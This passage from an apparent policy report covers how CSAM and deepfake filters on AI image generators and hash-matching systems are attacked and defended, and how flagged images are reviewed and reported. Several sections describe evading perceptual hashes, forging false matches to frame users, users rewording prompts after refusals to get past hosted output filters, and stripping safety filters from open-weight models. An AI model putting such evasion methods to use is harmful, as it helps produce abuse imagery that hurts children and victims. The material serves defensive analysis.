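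*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a November 2026 paper on unsolved problems in enforcing the law on abuse imagery, describes another approach. Researchers collect images of things that a model should not be able to generate and measure how accurately it can reconstruct them. An unusually accurate model stands out from the rest. For CSAM, the reference images would be illegal, so only an authorised body could run the test. The paper argues that methods like these would let investigators sort suspect models without creating and viewing harmful images, and could provide evidence that somebody had specialised a model for illegal material.

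In Britain, an audit may also affect a platform's legal position once the new offence takes effect. The Act protects a service that unknowingly stores an abuse image generator for a user, if it promptly removes the file or disables access once it learns what the file is. Ministers and courts will have to settle whether a flag from an automated audit counts as knowing. If it does, a platform that screens its uploads will have to act quickly on every flag, including the false ones.

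## What happens when people try to defeat the filter

The error rates given so far mostly describe filters that nobody was trying to fool. People who trade CSAM have a strong reason to try, and so does anyone who wants to get an innocent person reported. An attacker may want to hide an illegal image, make an innocent image look illegal, or learn what a hash list contains. These attacks harm different people and call for different defences.

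### Hiding an illegal image

Researchers have shown that people can alter a picture so that neither a perceptual hash nor a classifier detects it, though it looks almost the same to a viewer. The children in the pictures suffer most, because images that analysts have already confirmed and listed keep circulating.

In the report *Bugs in our Pockets*, 14 computer security experts (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed this research and found no simple remedy. A service could loosen its match threshold to catch the altered copies, but it would then flag more pictures than people could review. Adding more hashes helps less than one might hope, because a change that gets past one hash often gets past others.

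Defenders have relied partly on secrecy. PhotoDNA's algorithm is not public and does not run on users' devices, partly because of the risk of such attacks, according to *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), a Center for Democracy & Technology report on moderating encrypted services.

### Making an innocent image look illegal

Programmers have also made harmless pictures whose hashes match those of other images. If a service reports matches automatically, an attacker could send someone such a picture to bring them under suspicion. People already harass journalists by sending them real CSAM and then reporting them, and Abelson and colleagues warn that automated reporting could allow this harassment on a larger scale. Many false matches would also delay the review of real cases.

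Apple's abandoned plan had three defences against false matches. The threshold of about 30 matches was designed for accidents and offers much less protection against someone who produces false matches deliberately. The other two defences are better suited to this attack. Apple would have checked each match again using a different hash, which it planned to keep secret on its own servers so that attackers could not test their pictures against it. An employee would then have looked at the pictures and seen that they were harmless.

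An attacker could also try to corrupt the list of hashes. Apple planned to accept a hash only if child safety organisations in two separate jurisdictions had supplied it. Abelson and colleagues objected that two governments could cooperate, or that Apple could drop the rule under pressure. Classifiers have a similar weakness, because someone who influences the training data can influence the results. A company that uses user feedback to improve its CSAM classifier should therefore have a reviewer confirm each correction before it enters the training data.

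Framing someone is harder on an image generator, because the images in an account normally come from that user's own requests. The exceptions are hijacked accounts and apps that many people use through one developer's account. In those apps, the separate user codes described earlier help the provider find the person responsible.

### Learning what a list contains

Some hashes preserve enough of a picture for someone to reconstruct a crude thumbnail, and people in it can sometimes be recognised. A hash list therefore needs protecting even though it contains no images. A leak could expose victims again and let offenders find out which images companies can detect. Classifiers carry a related risk, because researchers have recovered sensitive training examples from other kinds of machine learning model.

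Apple's hashes were shorter than PhotoDNA's and appeared to reveal much less. Apple also planned to use cryptography so that the phone could not determine which photos had matched. For classifiers, Abelson and colleagues knew of only one real defence against extraction in 2021, which was to run the model on a trusted server, monitor the queries and cut off anyone who seemed to be trying to extract it.

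### Why a filter is safer on a server

Apple's NeuralHash shows how quickly exposure can weaken a detection system. The software was already on iPhones when Apple announced in August 2021 that it planned to detect child abuse material, and outsiders worked out how it operated in about two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code being published, anonymous programmers had created false matches. Apple delayed the launch after researchers published attacks.

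An attacker who has a filter on a personal device can test it thousands of times without the provider noticing. On a server, every test takes time and leaves a record, and the provider can change the filter overnight. Changing a filter on users' devices requires an update, and many older Android phones no longer receive updates. A server can also run larger models and compare activity across accounts. These security arguments against scanning on users' devices apply even if there is no privacy objection.

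The same applies to an image generator that runs entirely on a phone or laptop. If the output filter is also on the device, the user can study it as closely as programmers studied NeuralHash.

Keeping a filter on a server reduces the risk but does not remove it. Researchers have fooled hashing systems even with a limited number of queries. Secrecy also makes independent testing harder, which helps explain why the claim that PhotoDNA errs once in 50 billion times lasted so long. A provider can avoid much of this problem by publishing the filter's error rates and letting trusted outsiders test it, while keeping the model on its servers.

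Reporting weaknesses is harder than in ordinary software security, where a researcher can tell the vendor and wait for a fix before publishing. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* reports that the misuse of generative AI has no equivalent of the bodies that coordinate such reports for software. Services that make money by undressing people in photographs have no interest in a fix, and a warning might only help them evade detection. It is unclear whether researchers should publish detectors or give them only to vetted organisations, as OpenAI does with its classifier.

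### Rephrasing and retrying on a hosted generator

An output filter on a hosted generator is harder to attack than a social network's upload filter, provided that the company also checks the images users upload to the generator. Someone uploading a file to a social network controls every detail of the picture the filter checks. An output filter checks the generated picture before the user receives it, so the user can influence that picture only indirectly, through the request and any uploaded image.

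But the user can reword the request and try again with almost no effort, and each refusal reveals something about what the system blocks. The earlier calculation for repeated attempts assumed that every attempt had the same chance of success, which is too optimistic if the user learns from refusals.

Suppose a user's first attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of producing a prohibited picture, and each refusal raises the chance by 0.5 percentage points. The table compares this case with one where the user learns nothing from refusals, and one where a stronger system halves the chance of success on every attempt. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why stopping early matters.

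| System and user | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original system, user learns nothing | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| Original system, user learns from refusals | 7.3% | 66% |
| Stronger system, user learns from refusals | 3.7% | 41% |

If the operator stops this user after five attempts, the original system lets a prohibited picture through 7.3 percent of the time. If the user gets 20 attempts, the stronger system lets one through 41 percent of the time, so the limit on attempts matters more here than the improvement in the filter.

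An operator can also make refusals less informative by telling the user which rule the request broke, but not the classifier's score or which check stopped the request. This gives an illustrator with an innocent request enough information to appeal, but gives an attacker little help. Using several checks that examine different evidence makes it harder still for attackers to learn what gets through, because wording that passes the request check may still produce a picture that the output filter blocks. The refusal can also direct the user to a service that helps people worried about their sexual thoughts or behaviour.

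A limit is useful only if the user cannot easily start again with a new account, so the operator needs a way to recognise returning users. An account's behaviour can also be informative when its content is not available. Kamara and colleagues cite WhatsApp's statement that it banned more than 300,000 accounts a month for suspected sharing of CSAM, using information that its encryption does not hide, such as profile pictures and group details. Readers cannot tell from that figure how many of the bans were correct.

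The early history of image generators offers some evidence for combining defences. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in 2022 as a hosted service. It filtered the training data, requests and outputs, required users to register, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the system. Researchers still obtained some sexual images, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that anyone had successfully used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Such use could have gone unreported, since only OpenAI could see most of what users did. Grok was also a hosted service, yet its users made as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour, so hosting a model helps only if the company uses the control that hosting gives it.

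Kale and colleagues warn that the requests testers invent may not resemble those of real offenders. They recommend that companies use trusted organisations to share the harmful requests they encounter, so that a technique seen on one service can improve the defences of another. McDowell says that Runway keeps testing its safeguards as new techniques appear, within the limits of the law.

### When there is no provider to run the filter

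Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. Some developers supply a safety filter with the model, but Suriyakumar and colleagues identify the ease of removing such filters as the main difficulty in making open-weight models safe. Users also don't need an account, so the developer can't limit their attempts or keep a history of their use. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that no central authority can restrict a model's use once someone has downloaded it.

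According to Kale and colleagues, most AI-generated abuse material currently comes from open-source models. The IWF reports that offenders immediately started using several open-source video models released in 2025, the year its count of AI-generated videos surged. Even a perfect output filter on every commercial service would not affect what these models produce. The remaining defences are cleaner training data, rules for the sites that host models, criminal law, and detection wherever people share the images.

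### How much cleaning the training data achieves

A developer can make an open-weight model harder to misuse by training it on data without sexual images. Someone who wants such images must then train the model further, which takes skill, data and computing power.

Kamachee and colleagues present Stable Diffusion as evidence that filtering training data works. Stability AI released the first version in August 2022, after training it on web images that included adult material. That November it released version 2, trained on images filtered to remove such material. On one large site where people share adapted models, the researchers counted 37,075 sexual models based on the first version and 186 based on the second.

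Much of that difference arose because people built far fewer models of any kind on the second generation. The paper reports 0.49 sexual models for every other model in the first generation and 0.20 in the second, which implies about 76,000 non-sexual models based on the first and about 930 based on the second. Relative to other uses, sexual models were about two and a half times as common in the first generation, a much smaller difference than in the raw counts. But forum users said that people had abandoned version 2 because it could not produce sexual images, so the filtering may have caused some of its unpopularity. This supports filtering as a safeguard, but also shows why a developer competing for users might avoid it. All these figures concern adult material, not CSAM.

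Filtering doesn't always work so well. The developer of a popular open-weight video model also reported filtering its data, yet the researchers found that people used the model heavily to make sexual videos. The developer published too little about its method for anyone to tell what went wrong.

The experiment by Creţu and colleagues showed that people who can modify a model can undo even perfect filtering. Ó Ciardha and colleagues are more hopeful, citing research in which carefully selecting data made models more resistant to later tampering, but not immune. These findings are compatible, because filtering can slow down people who modify a model but may not stop all of them from restoring what the developer removed.

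Developers can also try to suppress a model's ability to produce sexual images after training. Black Forest Labs reports in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that such measures reduced serious vulnerabilities in its models by 77 to 98 percent, and that outside evaluations found less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities in its FLUX.2 models as in other leading open-weight image models. For an open-weight model, it matters more how many vulnerabilities return after somebody trains it further. Kamachee and colleagues examined technical reports on ten popular open-weight video models and found none that mentioned testing for this.

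A developer can keep the advantages of a server for a while by hosting a new model first, studying how people misuse it, and fixing problems before releasing the weights. Hosting costs more than publishing a file, and small teams and universities may not be able to afford it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, recommends strong safeguards from the moment users get access. It also cautions that stricter legislation could unintentionally make criminals of researchers who share open-weight models or burden start-ups with expensive moderation.

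None of these measures changes models already in circulation. In December 2023, researchers found CSAM in LAION-5B, a widely used collection of training images. Its maintainers released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the original. Cleaning training data will have more effect if new models become so much better that people stop using the old ones, which is more likely for video, where quality is improving quickly.

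### Rules for the sites that host models

Most people get open-weight models and adaptors from a few large sites, which can refuse or remove files designed for abuse. Stability AI has promised in *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* to set clear rules against such models on its own platform. Kale and colleagues report that enforcement varies between sites, and that most sites remove models after someone flags them instead of checking them first.

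Some sites compare uploads with a list of cryptographic hashes of known abuse models, but even a minor change to a model stops it from matching. Researchers are working on fingerprints that would survive such changes, but these are not yet reliable. Building the list is also difficult, because investigators may have to search sites dedicated to child abuse to find the models.

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, also lets developers run them as small web apps called Spaces. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) covers the most widely used Spaces and others that the investigators created. They found that 73 percent of the requests they monitored were sexual, and that 83 percent of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. They also found that 6.7 percent targeted a minor. That figure could be a share of all requests, of the sexual ones or only of those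 sexualising a person, so between 4 and 7 percent of all requests targeted a minor.

That is thousands of times higher than the base rate of 1 in 100,000 assumed earlier for a generator's outputs. The two aren't directly comparable, because these were requests to a particular set of tools, and a well-run commercial service would probably attract fewer such requests. But the result suggests that the base rate depends heavily on a service's reputation for refusing. These models also ran online, where the operator can check requests and pictures, so the difficulty of controlling downloaded models doesn't justify leaving hosted ones unchecked.

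Removing a model from one site may only move it to another. In May 2025 a large hosting site banned models that recreate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to a different site, where some stayed for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

### Whether obstacles reduce abuse or move it

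*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies this kind of displacement. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes closed. The researchers followed three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They used activity in each site's other sexual sections to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without these events.

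Activity on all three sites stayed at or above the estimate, and requests for new deepfakes rose as well. The researchers conclude that the law and the closure moved the activity without suppressing it. There is good evidence that activity moved, but the study did not compare the gains on these sites with the activity lost on the closed one, so it cannot show whether the total fell. The rise on one site began before either event. The data end four months after the law was enacted, so they are better evidence of the effect of announcing a law than of enforcing it. The researchers found no evidence that the sites were taking material down.

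Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles are worthwhile even when determined people can get around them. They cite research which found that removing links to pirated works from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while abuse material has no lawful version. Their stronger argument is that many of those who make sexual images of people they know are teenagers, and a teenager acting on impulse is more likely to give up when the tool is hard to find.

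Both sides may be right about different people. The sites in the displacement study attract users who are committed enough to post and request deepfakes, and these users are the least likely to be discouraged. Hosting rules and cleaner models probably do most to stop people who would never join such a site, and we can learn little about them by counting posts there. No study has yet measured either effect for CSAM.

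Criminal law could deter some of the committed group, but the new offences for making or supplying abuse generators are largely untested. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* found no prosecutions in England and Wales or the United States. It is hard to prove what a model was intended for when the police seize a computer that contains the model but no requests or pictures. Abuse images may also come from several files used together, none of which is an abuse generator by itself.

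### Detection where images are shared

When somebody makes an image on a private computer, the first opportunity to detect it comes when they share it. The social network or storage service that receives it must then detect it as it would any other new upload. Kamara and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which 84 percent of reported CSAM images had been reported only once, so a hash list would have had no earlier report to draw on. This is consistent with Google's estimate that 90 percent of the imagery it reports is known, because a small number of images can account for most reports. Generated images will probably increase the share that appears only once.

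No company's filter can catch an image that its maker never shares, and only a police search is likely to find it. If the image carries its generator's watermark, the watermark can help investigators distinguish someone who made abuse images from someone who downloaded them. Researchers disagree about whether such watermarks survive when people train the model further.

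## Reviewing flagged images and reporting them

A flag is only a reason to look more closely at an image. Someone has to decide whether the flag is right, what to do about the user and whether to make a report. A user who disagrees needs a way to object. A company that runs a generator can base these decisions on evidence that a social network rarely has: the user's request, any image the user uploaded, the image the model made and the time of each step.

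### From a flag to a decision

The first step can still be automatic. A hash check can spare reviewers from opening uploads that are on a list of known material. For a generated picture, a second model can judge the request, the upload and the output together. The company can take its time because the user does not have the picture yet, whereas a social network has often already published the image it is reviewing.

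A reviewer who sees all the evidence can also tell whether a user asked for an abuse image or asked for something innocent, such as a family at the beach, and the model sexualised a child unprompted. The pictures may look identical. Social networks never face the second case. In that case the company needs to fix the model, and if it also reports the picture, it should include the request, or police may mistake an innocent customer for a suspect.

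Reviewers should look at uploads before withheld outputs. An uploaded photograph that is not on any list of known abuse images may show a child who is being abused now, while a withheld output can wait a few hours. Sorting the queue by classifier score alone won't find the most urgent cases, because the score does not measure how much danger a child is in. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, NCMEC complained that Meta had failed 11 times to escalate signs that a child was suicidal. Meta has since changed its training and escalation rules.

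OpenAI advises developers to write a response plan that names who reviews flags, who handles urgent cases and who may act against a user. If a child is in immediate danger, the company should contact emergency services. Some people whose messages are flagged will be victims. OpenAI tells developers to direct children whose images are circulating to services such as Take It Down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses abuse.

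### What makes a report useful

NCMEC sorts reports by whether police can act on them. It calls a report a referral if the company supplied enough information, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location for the child or offender. It calls a report informational if the company supplied too little, or if the image has gone viral and NCMEC has received it many times. More than 4.5 million reports were informational in 2025.

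NCMEC needs to know where an offence happened to choose which police force to send the report to. It could not tell from more than a tenth of companies' reports that year, and about half of these were Amazon's reports on its training data. NCMEC also listed 12 companies for which it could not tell the location in more than half of all reports. Four of them are in the generative AI business: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI.

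X.AI could have sent better reports from the start. More than 90 percent of its 135,000 reports in 2025 at first contained too little information for police to act on. After NCMEC staff raised this at the company's headquarters and then with X Corp., X.AI resubmitted all its past reports with more user information, including locations. By August 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, X.AI was also including the request that produced a generated image, where there was one.

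Amazon had a better excuse, since a picture collected from the public web has no user to report. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying that it lacked the data for an actionable report and had used a separate channel to avoid weakening its other reports. Amazon now sends the picture's web address along with the file and its name, so NCMEC can ask the site's host to remove the picture. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025, and hosts took an average of 2.6 days to remove the material.

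A generative service can answer most of the questions an investigator will ask.

| What the report includes | What investigators learn from it |
|---|---|
| The request and the messages around it | What the user was trying to obtain |
| The uploaded file, marked as an upload | Whether there may be a real child to find |
| The output, marked as the model's work | Which picture is not an original photograph |
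| Whether the user received the output | Whether copies may be circulating |
| Time, IP address and port number | Which internet connection the user had |
| Email address, username and device ID | Who the user may be |

Discord has recently added the port number to its reports, which matters because an internet provider may give many customers the same IP address at once.

Companies can also report too much. TikTok and Discord routinely reported material unrelated to child exploitation, which NCMEC's staff then had to sort.

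Companies must preserve a report's contents for a year. A generative service has a particular reason to keep complete records, because it may replace the model within weeks and could not lawfully recreate the picture. Long chat logs also burden police. OpenAI is offering child safety units a tool that builds timelines from these logs and links each finding to the original text so that an investigator can check it.

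### What the 1.5 million reports were about

NCMEC received 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025. Amazon filed about 1.1 million of them about its training data, and those reports contained nothing that police could use. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the rest, which made up less than 2 percent of all the reports NCMEC received that year.

| Subject of the report | Reports |
|---|---|
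| CSAM that companies said they had found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text request | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, no text request included | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to tell what | 200,000+ |

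An earlier version, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), gave 133,000 for the last row. The later figure fits better because it brings the sum of the rows to about 400,000 and the total with Amazon's reports to 1.5 million.

Half of these reports are too vague to classify. Of the roughly 197,000 that NCMEC could classify, nearly nine in ten concerned a file the user had supplied. Only about 7,000 clearly concerned people who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images. This is a strong reason for companies to check uploads as carefully as outputs.

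It is weaker evidence about what users are doing. Known images are easier to detect than new ones, so cases involving uploads are probably over-represented. The largest category is also ambiguous, because "without text prompts included" could mean that the user typed nothing or that the company left the prompt out of its report. If companies often left prompts out, some of those 145,000 users were trying to make new abuse images, and NCMEC would have counted them with the 30,000 if it had received their prompts.

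Part of the trouble is NCMEC's form. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, sent in January 2026, Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher whose work on Amazon's reports appears above, asked for more detailed options than a single "Generative AI" box. Pfefferkorn pointed out that Amazon's division had gone from 84 reports a day to more than 2,000 without the public learning why. NCMEC replied that it was modernising its reporting systems over several years, but that reports could only be as good as the information companies chose to give. A better form would not have made Amazon attach the files, but a company that submits reports automatically will rarely explain anything the form has no field for.

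### Labelling the pictures

Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated. Companies labelled just over 11,000, about one for every 14 that NCMEC labelled, although the reporting form has let them do so since October 2023.

The label can save investigators weeks of trying to identify a room or a school uniform that a model generated. But the label isn't enough to close the case, because the picture may be an altered photograph of a real child. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

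People find it increasingly hard to tell AI-generated images from photographs by eye. *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* (2025), a paper by a Greek hotline, cites the IWF's warning that generated abuse images are becoming indistinguishable from real ones. Software faces the base rate problem again. NCMEC labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone, so AI-generated files were at most about 1 percent of those it labelled over the three years. If 100 of every 10,000 files were AI-generated, a detector that recognised 90 of them and mislabelled 1 percent of the 9,900 photographs would call 189 files AI-generated. Of those, 99 would be photographs, some perhaps of a child in danger.

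A company that runs a generative model knows which images the model made, but not where uploaded images came from. Its reports should therefore distinguish between images its model made, images its classifier labeled as AI-generated, and images of unknown origin. Investigators could rely on the first designation, treat the second as a hint, and examine images with the third as they would any unfamiliar photograph.

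### A father's medical photographs

The best-known wrong report involved a photograph that a human reviewer had checked. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times in August 2022. In early 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed an infection on his young son's body because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the pictures to Google's cloud storage, where a classifier flagged them. Two days later Google closed his account, and he lost his email, contacts, years of family photographs and Google phone service.

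Google reported him, and the police obtained warrants for his data. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but had trouble reaching him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google rejected his appeal and kept the account closed even after he sent it the police report. Google told Hill that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the pictures, and that a later review of the account had found a video it also considered a problem.

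Google's reviewers judged the father's pictures without knowing why he had taken them. A chatbot's operator may well know, because a parent who sends the chatbot the same photograph will probably ask whether the rash needs treatment, and a reviewer can read the question. The question cannot settle the matter alone, since anyone can type an innocent explanation, but it should be enough to stop a company from closing an account based only on the picture.

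European law has since made it easier for users to object. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, in full effect since February 2024, a service that stores users' content must give reasons when it suspends an account. Online platforms above a certain size must also let users complain for free for at least six months after the suspension, and may not leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. Users of these platforms can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision does not bind the company. The complaints rules cover services that make users' content public, so a private photo store or a stand-alone image generator may fall outside them.

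Companies can offer appeals without a law requiring them to. A different reviewer should hear the appeal, and while it is pending the company should let the user download unrelated files and keep their phone number. If the appeal succeeds, the company should also correct its report, which Amazon showed is possible when it withdrew more than a million reports. If police find that no crime took place, the company should review its own decision, which did not happen in San Francisco.

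### The people who look

Checking more flagged images can harm reviewers' mental health. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American content moderators who said the work had damaged theirs. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence et al., 2024) found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter of the moderators surveyed. Those who saw distressing material more often were more distressed, but the link was weaker among people with supportive colleagues and among those who heard that their work mattered. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it can't prove that the images caused the distress, though the pattern is what we would expect if they did.

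The surest way to protect reviewers is to show them fewer images. An image generator's operator can use hash matching, let reviewers read the request before they open the image, and stop reviewing an account once it has enough evidence. If reviewers receive 50 abusive outputs a day from ten accounts, and two confirmed images are enough to close an account and report its user, they need to open only 20 of the 50. Stopping early suits outputs better than uploads, because any unopened upload could show a child who needs help.

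Changing how the images look can also help reviewers, with some loss of accuracy. Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, found that displaying images in grey eased the emotional effect on reviewers, while blurring them completely made the work difficult. Because a reviewer cannot see a rash in grey, the display should start in grey but let the reviewer switch to colour before any decision that could lead to a report.

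At a start-up, one person may review and report all the flagged images. OpenAI's guide recommends training, support and a well-being programme for reviewers, which a company that small may have to get from outside.

### Warning the user

A company can also intervene before a user has done anything that would justify a report. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced warnings in ChatGPT that interrupt attempts to find abuse material. The user reads about the consequences and where to get help. OpenAI removes the conversation and suspends access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but the user can still reach specialist support. Newsroom America reports that repeated violations may lead to longer suspensions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

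The warning is a middle step between a refusal, which barely affects the user, and a ban. It can reach someone who is curious or frightened by their own behaviour, and if the system is wrong, the user loses access for a day instead of losing the account. A day is still a long time for a survivor who was writing about childhood abuse. When the company has found CSAM, a warning cannot replace a report, because the law requires the company to file one.

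The largest test of this approach took place on Pornhub in the UK. Anyone who searched for terms linked to CSAM saw a notice that such material was illegal and a chatbot that offered details of Stop It Now, a service for people worried about their own behaviour. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, counted 2.8 million displays between March 2022 and August 2023. In 82 percent of cases the user did not search for such material again in that session, according to *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026), and such searches fell while the chatbot was running.

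The 82 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of those people would have searched only once anyway. If 70 percent would have stopped without a warning, the warning accounts for 12 percentage points. The fall in searches over time is better evidence, although the evaluators' own slides, *reThink Chatbot*, note that the effect weakened and suggest changing the page. Google has since tested changes to the wording and layout of its search warning in several countries, and users triggered the warning again less often within a session, according to *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026).

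Far fewer people sought help. The 2.8 million displays led to 1,656 requests for information, about one in 1,700, and to 490 visits to Stop It Now's website. The helpline identified 68 callers who had used the chatbot. Still, the warning costs almost nothing to show and may reach people no other service would.

Interviews with offenders are less encouraging. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants had never seen a warning, and the rest said the warnings did not work. But the participants had been arrested, so the sample was unlikely to include anyone whom a warning had stopped. The interviews show that some people ignore warnings, but not how many.

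The wording of a warning seems to matter. When researchers asked people to rank search warnings, they judged messages about the law the most effective deterrent, and messages about accessible help and personal benefit more likely to lead someone to seek help. These were opinions, and people may behave differently in practice. ChatGPT's warning combines both approaches.

*Engagement in a web-based intervention for individuals who committed sexual offenses* describes a trial of Prevent It, an anonymous online therapy programme that recruited mainly from dark web forums. The 76 people who used it reported a small but statistically significant drop in weekly viewing of abuse material compared with 78 who received a placebo programme. Because participants reported their own viewing, the true effect could be smaller.

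Nearly all the evidence on warnings covers a single session on a search page. OpenAI can follow an account for longer, so it could check whether people who receive a warning try again after the 24 hours. If it also varied the wording at random, it could learn which message works best.

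## Limiting what detection reveals about users

To warn, ban or report a user, a company has to know something about what that user did. It usually finds out by checking everyone, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. How much privacy those people lose depends on where the check runs, who learns the result and who can change what the check looks for.

### Where the check runs

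Abelson and colleagues, security experts who examined scanning on users' devices, distinguish private spaces from public ones. A blog is public even if its author runs it from a computer at home. Encrypted messengers and home file servers are private. Cloud backups and online drives fall in between.

| Where the check runs | Who can already see the content | Who learns of a match | Who could widen the search |
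|---|---|---|---|
| Public website | Anyone | Whoever runs the search | Anyone, but only across public material |
| Company's server | The user and the company | The company | The company, or a government that can compel it |
| User's device, with reports to the company | The user | The company, then perhaps the police | Whoever controls the software or the hash list |
| User's device, with a warning only | The user | The user | Whoever controls the software |

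Most companies check files on their own servers. The files are already there, and when users sign up, they accept rules about what they may store or send. People often share a link to a file in the cloud instead of sending the file, so a company can check shared files without examining those that only one person can see.

End-to-end encryption prevents a service from scanning messages on its servers, because only the sender and the chosen recipients hold the keys. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking content on the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption. Kamara and colleagues looked for methods that preserve the guarantees of encryption, and judged user reports and analysis of metadata (such as account details and how often someone posts) the most likely to do so. A recipient who reports a message reveals only what the sender chose to show them. Reporting helps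 a child who receives a threat, but it does little about a group whose members all want the material.

A device can check content without informing anyone else. Apple's Communication Safety feature looks for nudity in pictures that children send or receive, and warns the child without telling Apple. In *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, the software developer Tsai (2025) wondered whether this feature would satisfy a proposed European law on scanning. A reader replied that the feature protects children from nude pictures, whereas the law is meant to catch adults who share CSAM.

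### How Apple's system would have worked

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to find known abuse images among photos stored in iCloud without searching everyone's pictures on its servers. The phone would do the matching, and a cryptographic protocol would hide the result from the phone, and from Apple until an account had about 30 matches.

Child safety organisations would supply the hashes. Apple would scramble them with a secret key that stayed on its servers, then put the scrambled list on every phone, where nobody could turn the entries back into hashes. When a user uploaded a photograph to iCloud, the phone would compute its NeuralHash, look up the corresponding place in the list and use the entry there to make an encryption key. The phone would use that key to encrypt a "safety voucher", a file containing the hash and a low-resolution copy of the photograph, and send it with the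 upload.

Apple's server could rebuild the key to a voucher only if the photograph's hash matched a listed hash. The phone could not tell which vouchers Apple could open, so a user could not use it to learn what was on the list.

Each voucher had a second lock inside the first, and one key opened the inner locks of all the vouchers in an account. The phone would split this key among the vouchers using threshold secret sharing. Suppose the threshold is two matches and the key is the number 7. The phone draws a straight line that has height 7 at position zero, such as 7 + 3x, and puts a different point from the line in each voucher, such as (1, 10) in one and (2, 13) in another. A line through a single point can have any height at zero, so one point does not reveal the key. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a curve that takes at least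 30 points to determine. Real systems use arithmetic in which 29 points reveal nothing about the key.

Since Apple could open the outer lock only on matches, it could collect points only from matches. The phone would also send occasional decoys that looked like matches but contained useless points, so Apple could not count the real ones. Above the threshold, Apple could open only the matching vouchers. It would then run the second hash and the human review described earlier. If the reviewer confirmed the matches, Apple would close the account and report the user to NCMEC. The user could appeal.

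### Why Apple gave it up

Abelson and colleagues acknowledged that Apple had used some of the best people in cryptography, but still rejected the design. Their main objection was that only policy limited the system to child abuse images. A hash list can include the hash of any picture, including a lawful one a government dislikes, and a software update could extend the search from photographs in iCloud to other files on the phone. They pointed out that the EU's statements on encryption already covered terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. Unlike antivirus software, which scans a device for its user's benefit, Apple's system would have worked against the user.

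Apple replied that it would refuse any government's request to add other images. Besides the two-jurisdiction rule described earlier, it planned to put the same list on every iPhone worldwide, so no government could have a list made for its own citizens.

Outsiders still could not have checked the list, because possessing the images behind it is a crime. Apple planned to publish a single fingerprint of the whole list, so that users could at least confirm that their phone had the same list as everyone else's. A changed fingerprint would have shown that Apple had altered the list, but not what it had added.

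The other main fear was false accusations. Apple relied on the 30-match threshold and its reviewers to prevent them, but NeuralHash's errors on portraits, described earlier, show why critics doubted that an average error rate would protect every user equally.

Defenders compared Apple's design with scanning on servers, which reveals much more because the company can see every photograph, while critics compared it with a phone that nobody searches. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at British intelligence, argued in 2022 that client-side scanning could be safe in many situations if designers chose the right safeguards. Abelson and colleagues had concluded that no design would help the police substantially without endangering law-abiding people. Much of this disagreement is about whether governments and companies will keep to their safeguards, a question that cryptography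 cannot settle.

Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photographs. In 2023, it explained its decision to a campaign group that wanted the scanning back, adopting its critics' argument that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

Because of the decision, Apple was clearly leaving abuse images undetected that a hash check would have found. Apple sent 267 reports to the CyberTipline in 2023, while Google sent about 1.5 million. The gap reflects how much each company searched, so it does not show how much abuse material was on either service.

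### Europe's temporary rule

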